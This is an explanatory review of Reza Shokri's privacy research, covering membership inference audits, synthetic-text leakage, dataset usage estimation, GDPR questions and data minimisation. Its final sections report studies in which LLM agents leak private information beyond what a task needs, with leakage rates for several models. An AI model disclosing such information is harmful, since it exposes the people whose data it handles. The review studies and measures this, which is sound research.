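Some organisations want to release artificial data in place of sensitive records. In *The Canary's Echo* (2025), Meeus, Wutschitz, Shokri and colleagues tested whether artificial text still reveals the originals. They trained the language model Mistral-7B further on film reviews or news articles and had it write as many new texts as there were originals. Their attacker saw only the new texts.

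To measure leakage, the team made 1,000 "canaries", artificial records that an auditor inserts to see whether an attack can find them. They included each canary with a probability of one half and repeated the included ones up to 16 times. The attacker counted pairs of adjacent words in the synthetic text to estimate how likely each canary was, then compared the result with four reference models. With canaries that resembled ordinary records, this attack had an AUC of 0.74 for reviews and 0.68 for news. An attacker with access to the model's output probabilities had AUCs of 0.91 and 0.99.

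Publishing only synthetic text reduces leakage but does not end it. A canary had to appear 8 to 16 times as often in the training data to be as exposed through the synthetic text as through the model. The model rarely copied long passages. In one test, about 30 of a canary's word pairs appeared in the synthetic text if the model had trained on the canary, compared with 28 if it had not.

The choice of canary also affects the audit. Auditors usually plant strange, unpredictable text, because models memorise it well. But a model asked for a normal film review is unlikely to produce strange text, so these canaries make synthetic data look safer than it is. Meeus and colleagues therefore tried canaries with an ordinary beginning and an unusual ending. For reviews, the AUC was 0.67 for wholly unusual canaries, 0.74 for wholly ordinary ones and 0.76 for the best mixture. But at a false positive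 rate of 1%, the strictest they report, the attack caught only 6.9% of the mixed canaries, compared with 10.1% of the wholly ordinary ones.

### Estimating how much of a dataset a developer used

Copyright disputes often depend on how much of a work someone used. In *How Much of My Dataset Did You Use?* (2025), Tong, Ye, Shokri and colleagues found that yes-or-no tests handle partial use badly. Such a test may detect use when a model trained on half of a dataset, but miss it when the model trained on 60%.

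Their method, data usage inference, runs a membership attack on every record and corrects the total for the attack's errors:

estimated share used = (share flagged − false positive rate) / (true positive rate − false positive rate)

Suppose an attack flags 40% of the records, with a true positive rate of 0.6 and a false positive rate of 0.2. The estimated share of records used in training is (0.4 − 0.2)/(0.6 − 0.2), or one half. This is consistent with the flag rate: if the developer used 500 of 1,000 records, the attack would flag 300 of the used records and 100 of the unused ones, or 40% of the total.

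To learn the error rates, the data owner trains at least one reference model on a random half of the dataset and counts the attack's mistakes. Tong and colleagues tested this on sets of 500 images from CIFAR-10. With one reference model and a simple network, the average error was at most 7 percentage points, compared with 33 for the uncorrected count. For a larger network that memorised less, the average error was at most 18 points with one reference model and 7 with 42. The correction is also fairly accurate when the developer deliberately chose unusual or typical records, with a maximum error of about 11 points, compared with more than 60 for a statistical method that assumes random selection.

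Text was harder to audit. The team trained GPT-2, a small 2019 language model, on different shares of 50 books from 2023. The estimates were off by an average of 3 percentage points when the true share was 60%, but by 17 points when the model had trained on none of the text. An error that large could make a developer who used none of the books appear to have trained on them.

The estimate also depends heavily on the assumed error rates. If the false positive rate in the example were 0.4 instead of 0.2, the same 40% of flags would mean that the developer had used none of the data. Tong and colleagues assume that the data owner knows how the developer trained the model and can train similar ones, which an author usually can't do for a large commercial system. *Dataset Usage Inference without Shadow Models or Held-out Data* (Łapacz, Pawlak and colleagues, 2026) removes the need for these reference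 models by generating synthetic examples that weren't in the training data, and reports reliable estimates for large image generators. The method depends on how closely the synthetic examples resemble the real ones.

### Can an outsider prove it?

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, argue that outsiders can't establish an attack's false positive rate. To convince a judge, an accuser must show that the attack would rarely flag the work if the model had not trained on it. Measuring this directly means retraining the model many times without the work, but the accuser doesn't know the rest of the training data and couldn't afford the computing.

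Testing the attack on other texts from outside the training set does not measure its false positive rate for the disputed text. Zhang and colleagues imagine a text that a model predicts well in half of all training runs even without having been trained on it, while it always predicts other unseen texts poorly. A test on those other texts would suggest a false positive rate of zero, but the true rate for the disputed text is 50%.

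They also find problems with each common source of comparison texts. Articles published after the model's training cutoff mention new events, which may be enough to make them harder for the model to predict. Choosing texts from just before and just after the cutoff reduces the difference, but it provides little evidence about older works, and developers don't always report the cutoff accurately. Comparing a published work with its unpublished drafts fails because other pages on the internet go on to discuss the published version. Suppose J.K. Rowling had chosen her hero's name by flipping a coin between "Harry Potter" and "Leo Osborne". A model that wasn't trained on the books would still assign "Harry Potter" a higher probability, because the name appears in reviews, fan sites and Wikipedia.

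Zhang and colleagues accept three kinds of proof:

- **Random canaries:** A publisher hides a random string in an article and later checks how the model ranks it among all the strings it could have chosen. If the model never saw the string, the chance that it ranks among the top k of N possibilities is at most k/N. A place in the top 1% therefore has a false positive rate of at most 1%.
- **Watermarks:** An author uses a secret random key to favour certain words slightly, then tests for the same pattern in the model's output.
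- **Extraction:** An accuser gets the model to reproduce a long, distinctive passage that it would be very unlikely to write by chance.

Canaries and watermarks must be in place before the developer collects the data, and extraction works only on passages the model has memorised. A developer might also contest a correct accusation. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) shows how a model's owner can forge a training log that appears to prove the model was trained without the disputed record.

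Many attacks also barely work on large models. *Dataset Inference for Data Provenance and Privacy Auditing in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) cites evidence that attacks on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind many AI products, do little better than guessing as training sets grow. *Exploring the limits of strong membership* (2025) found that computationally intensive attacks can succeed on language models, but with an AUC below 0.7 in practical settings. Randomness in training also made many verdicts on single records no more stable than a coin flip.

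Shokri's own warnings mostly concern bad audits. The *Tracing Data in AI* abstract lists "common misunderstandings and pitfalls" as a topic, and several appear in his papers. Zarifzadeh and colleagues warn that earlier attacks become unreliable when the auditor has few reference models or when non-members differ from the training data. Meeus and colleagues warn that ignoring how information reaches synthetic text can create a "false sense of privacy". Tong and colleagues suggest designing datasets so that owners can guarantee a false positive rate, and Zhang and colleagues recommend something similar.

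### Attempts to repair outside audits

*Causal Evaluation of Membership Inference Attacks* (Even, Berenfeld and colleagues, 2026) defines memorisation as the causal effect of including a record in the training data on the attack's score for that record. Retraining a model many times, with records included at random, is like a randomised medical trial. Training once with many randomly chosen records takes less computation, but the records can affect one another's scores. An auditor who studies a finished model has the added problem that the records used in training may have differed from the others from the start, as in a medical study where healthier people chose the treatment.

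Even and colleagues adjust for such differences statistically, and they tested pretrained and fine-tuned language models. The adjustment works only if the auditor has measured the relevant differences and there are comparable records among members and non-members. In *Shift-Aware Score Transport for Privacy Auditing Without Retraining*, Yang, Pradhan and colleagues (2026) found that uncorrected audits can greatly overestimate leakage. Their method predicts how non-members resembling the training data would have scored, and it lowers the leakage estimate more the further it has to extrapolate. It still requires a set of known members, which an outsider in a dispute may not have.

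Rossi and colleagues avoid the comparison problem by using random strings that already occur in training data, such as cryptographic hashes, shortened web addresses and cryptocurrency wallet addresses. Anyone can generate more strings of the same type, so an auditor can rank the real one against new ones, as with a planted canary. Suppose a dataset contains 20 such strings and the auditor generates 99 alternatives for each. If the model wasn't trained on the dataset, each real string should rank first only 1% of the time. If the strings are also independent, the chance that five or more of the 20 rank first is about one in 700,000.

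In tests on the open models Pythia and OLMo, whose training data are known, the method identified the datasets used in training, with no false positives. It is the most promising of these repairs for code and technical forums, where strings such as hashes are common, but it doesn't help with most novels, which contain none. If other websites repeat a hash, a model may have learnt it from them, and the test then shows only that the string was somewhere in the training data.

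A developer can also hide its use of a text. In *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing*, Ertan, Böge and colleagues (2026) imagine a dispute in which the accused company paraphrased the texts before training. They trained language models on paraphrases and ran nine membership inference attacks using the original wording. The attacks became much less accurate, although the models kept the underlying knowledge. A negative result therefore can't clear a company, and they conclude that membership inference is insufficient evidence on its own. They point out that in *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025), a US copyright case about training on books, the court relied on documents and the company's admissions, without any technical analysis of the model's behaviour.

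## What role does he give privacy measurement in AI governance and safety?

Shokri's main proposal for AI governance is that developers, who know what is in their training data, should measure how much their own models leak and answer for the result. This avoids the need for proof from outsiders. He and Sasi Kumar Murakonda made this case in the 2020 paper on ML Privacy Meter, and he repeated it in a 2022 talk. In later joint work, he studies two questions that such an audit can't settle: whether keeping less data protects people, and how to stop an AI agent from passing on private information it comes across in its work.

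### The case for measuring a model's risk

Murakonda and Shokri argue as follows:

1. Models retain information about individuals in their training data and can reveal it through their predictions or parameters.
2. Data protection law requires organisations to protect personal data when they use it in AI systems.
3. Risk assessments usually look for security breaches and unauthorised access to the data, so they miss leakage through the model.
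4. Developers must therefore estimate the risk from the model itself and take steps to reduce it.

Language models provide direct evidence for the first premise. *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (Brown, Lee et al., 2022), which Shokri co-wrote, cites an attack that recovered a person's full name, address and phone number from GPT-2. In their paper on the auditing framework PrivacyGuard, Melis, Grange and colleagues (2025) tested the open language model Pythia-12B on 10,000 emails from the energy company Enron. Given 50 tokens (words or parts of words) from an email, the model reproduced the next 50 about 5% of the time.

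Shokri went further in the abstract of his 2022 talk, writing that large models "need to be considered as some type of personal data". On this view, a company can't meet its duties just by locking away or deleting the dataset, because the model also needs protection. The abstract doesn't specify how much leakage turns a model into personal data, or which legal duties would then apply. Strobel and Shokri are more cautious in their 2022 article. They don't call models personal data, but they point out that British and American official reports name membership inference as a threat to confidentiality.

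Shokri wants audits to inform the data protection impact assessment, which Article 35 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires for high-risk processing. Murakonda and Shokri say the assessment aims to identify, analyse and minimise threats to data, and they expect their tool to help with all three. Suppose a hospital audits a model and finds an attack that identifies 5% of the patients in the training data at a false positive rate of 0.1%. The hospital can identify the most exposed patients, retrain the model with stronger protection and record both results in the assessment. But it can't learn from the audit how much harm a disclosure would do, or whether it should have used the records at all.

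### Do the legal premises hold?

Article 35 of the GDPR requires an assessment only where processing is likely to create a high risk to people's rights and freedoms, so Murakonda and Shokri overstate its scope when they write that it makes one mandatory for projects involving "innovative technologies such as machine learning". In *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), the European Data Protection Board, which works to ensure that national authorities apply the GDPR consistently, asks those authorities to check whether developers have documented any decision that an assessment was unnecessary, so some AI projects evidently don't need one. Melis and colleagues also overstate the article when they write that it requires a quantitative analysis, because it doesn't prescribe a numerical method for assessing the risks.

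The fourth step, that developers "must" estimate the risk, also goes further than the guidance cited for it. Murakonda and Shokri cite a European Commission white paper, a draft White House memorandum, a consultation draft from the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) and a draft list of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The ICO draft recommended that organisations identify and minimise such threats. These documents show that officials took the risk seriously by 2020, but none created a legal duty to test a model with membership inference. NIST published a fuller taxonomy of attacks and defences in January 2024, but it is a standards body that doesn't enforce data protection law.

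### When a model counts as personal data

The EDPB's opinion partly supports Shokri's 2022 claim. It accepts that personal data can remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters even if nobody designed the model to reveal them. But it leaves authorities to judge each model separately and does not classify all large models as personal data. A model trained on personal data is anonymous only if two things are very unlikely for every person in that data:

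- someone extracts personal data about them directly from the model
- someone obtains such data by querying it, whether on purpose or by accident.

Authorities must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. They may therefore demand stronger tests of a public model than of one that only a company's employees can access. A model built to imitate a particular person's voice from recordings can't be anonymous, because it reproduces personal data by design.

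Developers benefit greatly from proving that their models are anonymous. If operating a model involves no personal data, the GDPR doesn't apply to that operation, even if the developer broke the law in training the model. If an authority can't confirm that the developer took effective measures to make the model anonymous, it may find that the developer failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance.

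This gives privacy audits a legal use. The EDPB lists membership inference among the attacks that developers could test against, and it wants to see who ran the tests, when, how and with what results. It also warns that passing a test is evidence of resistance only to the attacks it covers.

Two gaps remain between Shokri's measurements and the legal standard. The opinion sets no numerical threshold, so an authority must still decide what true positive rate or value of ε makes a risk "insignificant". The 2022 article also measures average risk, but the legal standard covers every individual, so a low average isn't enough if the model exposes a few people. ML Privacy Meter also produces risk scores for single records, which are more relevant to that standard.

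The opinion cites Shokri's 2017 attack and his paper with Brown. It also cites Carlini and colleagues, who criticised average accuracy, and Zhang and colleagues, who dispute that membership inference can prove a model was trained on someone's data. The legal question predates Shokri's talk, since the opinion lists a 2018 article by Michael Veale, Reuben Binns and Lilian Edwards on data protection law and attacks that recover training data.

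### Uptake and advisory roles

Melis and colleagues at Meta built PrivacyGuard, which uses some of Shokri's methods, including the RMIA attack. They name ML Privacy Meter as one of the two main open-source tools for privacy auditing.

The paper's own results depend on which attack and measure are used. On image classifiers, RMIA with three reference models had an AUC of 56.7%, against 53.0% for the offline version of LiRA and 60.7% for the online version, which takes more compute. The paper also uses the attacks to estimate a lower bound on ε. Online LiRA gave a value of 2.37, but the range for RMIA included zero, so RMIA didn't clearly detect a leak by that measure. The paper doesn't show how Meta acts on such results, or whether any regulator accepts them.

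Shokri has also advised public bodies. The OECD lists him as a member of its Expert Group on AI, Data and Privacy. In October 2023 he spoke about data protection in machine learning at the *Technical Sharing Session on Trustworthy AI* (2023), run by IMDA, Singapore's digital development authority. That December he took part in the Singapore Conference on AI for the Global Good, whose website lists him as a "sherpa". According to the Topos Institute's *SCAI* (2024), an account by one of the organisers, 42 delegates spent three days reducing 170 questions about AI to 12, on subjects from safety evaluation to education. SCAI (2023) states that the questions don't necessarily represent the views of individual participants, so they are not evidence of Shokri's own priorities. His 2022 article and his papers on ML Privacy Meter and data minimisation don't discuss alignment or catastrophic risk.

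### Does keeping less data protect people?

Data minimisation is the legal principle that an organisation should hold only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose. Ganesh, Shokri and colleagues (2024), in *The Data Minimization Principle in Machine Learning*, examined the principle in six data protection laws, including those of the EU, California and Brazil. They turned it into an optimisation problem:

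minimise |B| subject to J(θ_min) − J(θ_full) ≤ α

B is a table that marks each value in the dataset as kept or removed, and |B| is the number kept. J is a model's average loss on the original data. θ_full is the model trained on all the data, and θ_min is the model trained only on the kept values. α is the largest acceptable increase in loss. This formulation treats the model's performance as the stated purpose, so a value is unnecessary if the model performs almost as well without it.

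Suppose a lender holds 20 facts about each of 1,000 applicants, or 20,000 values. If it can train an acceptable model on 5,000 of those values, it should remove the rest. The values it keeps can differ from person to person, so the lender might keep one applicant's medical history and remove another's.

Solving the problem exactly would take too much computation, so the team compared three approximate algorithms with three simpler methods, such as removing people at random or dropping the same facts for everyone. On records of 11,162 bank customers, the best algorithm kept 18.75% of the values and lost 2% in accuracy. With 6.25% of the values, accuracy fell by 5%.

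There were also many ways to choose what to keep. The team ran one algorithm five times, keeping a quarter of the bank data each time, and the two most similar results overlapped by only 25.5%. The law's wording gives no basis for choosing one of these versions over another, though they may expose different facts about different people.

The team then supposed that an attacker had stolen the reduced dataset, and tested two risks:

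- **Re-identification:** The attacker has a person's record from another source and ranks the stolen records by how well they match it. The score is 1 if the right record always comes first, and 0.5 if it always comes second. On a set of 1,797 handwritten digits, most algorithms left the score close to 1 even after removing about 80% of the data.
- **Reconstruction:** The attacker fills in the missing values using correlations found in public data. This risk remained significant on both datasets, even in the smallest versions.

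Removing the same facts from everyone's records did little to prevent re-identification, because a few remaining values can be enough to single someone out. Facts about a person are also often correlated, so a removed fact can sometimes be inferred from the others. Removing randomly chosen people's entire records worked better, because an attacker can't find a record that isn't in the data.

The re-identification test is close to a worst case, since the attacker already holds each person's complete original record. The reconstruction test counts an inference from population patterns as a privacy risk, because the attacker applies those patterns to a real person's stolen record. In his work on models, Shokri uses a narrower idea of privacy and doesn't count inferences from population patterns as leaks.

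Ganesh and colleagues also tried a minimisation algorithm that weighs privacy when choosing what to remove, for example by targeting facts with many distinct values, which identify people more easily. On the digits, this more than halved the re-identification risk for the same loss of accuracy. It also helped on the bank data but not on a set of employment records, a failure the team attributes to poor tuning. Some minimisation algorithms also made the trained model more resistant to membership inference. But the team warns that minimisation tends to remove records that resemble the majority, which could leave minorities more exposed.

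The algorithms need the full dataset to work out which values are unnecessary, so they can help an organisation keep less data but not decide in advance what not to collect. *SoK* (Staab, Jovanović and colleagues, 2025), a survey whose authors include two of Shokri's co-authors, places minimisation in a wider framework that covers different points in the data pipeline and different kinds of attacker.

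### From memorisation to disclosure

The work on minimisation still treats privacy as protecting records. Brown and colleagues argue that this doesn't suit language, because people constantly write about one another. In their example, Alice texts Bob that she is getting divorced, and Bob tells Charlie. Deleting Alice's messages from the training data leaves her secret in Bob's messages. Even Bob's question to Alice about custody of her children reveals the divorce without mentioning it.

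This is a problem for both of the usual protections. Software that removes private details from text can recognise a phone number in a standard format, but it may miss one spelled out in words and is very unlikely to detect the private information in Bob's question. Differential privacy limits the influence of one record, but Alice's secret has no clear boundary and may appear in many people's records. Repeating a secret doesn't make it less private, either. For example, more than 300 journalists discussed the Panama Papers, a leak of documents about shell companies, for a year before publishing.

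Brown and colleagues instead adopt contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's theory that privacy depends on the norms of each setting. Those norms vary with who the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is and the terms on which people share it. For example, a patient can properly share a diagnosis with a doctor, but the doctor can't properly pass it on to the patient's employer.

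In "What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?", Shokri and his co-authors conclude that developers should train language models only on text that its writers meant for the public. Being visible online isn't enough, since a social media post may be meant for friends or may expose someone else's secret. Individual consent isn't enough either, because one person can't consent on another's behalf. The obvious objection is that developers would have less training data and would have to judge the writer's intention for every text, while the paper itself describes very large datasets as essential to high performance.

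AI agents raise a further privacy problem because they may need to read private information that was never in their training data. An assistant that books a medical appointment needs some of the patient's history, but it shouldn't send the clinic everything in the patient's email. Membership inference can't detect this kind of disclosure, and training with differential privacy doesn't prevent it. Shokri's work on this problem is his closest to AI safety because it concerns how an agent behaves when it acts for someone.

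*Can LLMs Keep a Secret?* (2023), by Niloofar Mireshghallah, Shokri and others, introduced a test of this ability with four levels of difficulty. At the first, the model judges only how sensitive a type of information is. The second adds who would receive it and why. At the third and fourth, the model must also work out what different people know, and the fourth includes tasks such as summarising a meeting. GPT-4's judgments of sensitivity had a correlation of 0.8 with people's at the first level, but its judgments of whether sharing was appropriate had a correlation of only 0.1 at the third.

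### Training agents to withhold information

In *Contextual Integrity in LLMs via Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Lan, Inan and colleagues, including Shokri, tried two remedies. The first is a prompt that tells the model to work out, before it responds, which details a task requires and which it should withhold. The second adds reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for completing the task with appropriate information and penalises it for disclosing anything else. They trained the models on only about 700 synthetic examples, then tested them on PrivacyLens, a separate human-annotated benchmark that includes actions such as sending messages.

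Microsoft's *Reducing Privacy leaks in AI* gives the results for four models. Another language model scored their helpfulness, with 3 as the highest score.

| Model | Leakage: original | Leakage: prompt | Leakage: after training | Helpfulness: original | Helpfulness: prompt | Helpfulness: after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 47.9% | 28.8% | 31.1% | 1.78 | 1.17 | 1.84 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 50.3% | 44.8% | 33.7% | 1.99 | 2.13 | 2.08 |
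| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.2% | 21.3% | 18.5% | 1.05 | 1.29 | 1.18 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 52.9% | 42.8% | 33.9% | 2.37 | 2.27 | 2.30 |

Training cut leakage by 17 to 19 percentage points in three of the models, with little change in helpfulness. For Mistral, the prompt alone reduced leakage slightly more, but it also made the model much less helpful. Llama became slightly more helpful after training, but its leakage didn't fall. It leaked the least before training but was also the least helpful, which may partly explain its low leakage. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026), which has a chapter on this work, describes the improvements as consistent across model families, but the Llama result is an exception. The other three models still leaked in about a third of cases after training.

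*Position* (2025) argues that researchers have applied contextual integrity inadequately to language models. The theory relies on norms that people actually hold, but Lan and colleagues trained their models on automatically generated examples. The models' improvement on PrivacyLens, which uses human judgments, is some evidence that they learnt more than patterns in the synthetic data. But norms differ between cultures and change over time, and a fixed benchmark can test only some of them.

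Fixed tests may also understate the risk. In a separate project, Microsoft researchers converted PrivacyLens into live tasks in which agents used real tools such as email. When the prompt only asked for discretion, the leakage rate of OpenAI's o3 rose from 17.4% on the fixed version to 24.3% on the live one. Checking each flow of information before the agent acted kept live leakage to 6.7% without retraining the model, but the rate was still 16.7% on more complex tasks with three tools.

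Small risks also add up when someone uses an agent every day. Schneier on Security's *LLMs and Contextual Integrity* (2026) quotes another study in which GPT-5's violations rose from 0.1% after one task to 9.6% after 40. Running the same prompt five times raised the figure to 25.1%, because the model disclosed different details on different runs. Asking the model to protect privacy didn't solve the problem, since the model tended to share either everything or nothing.
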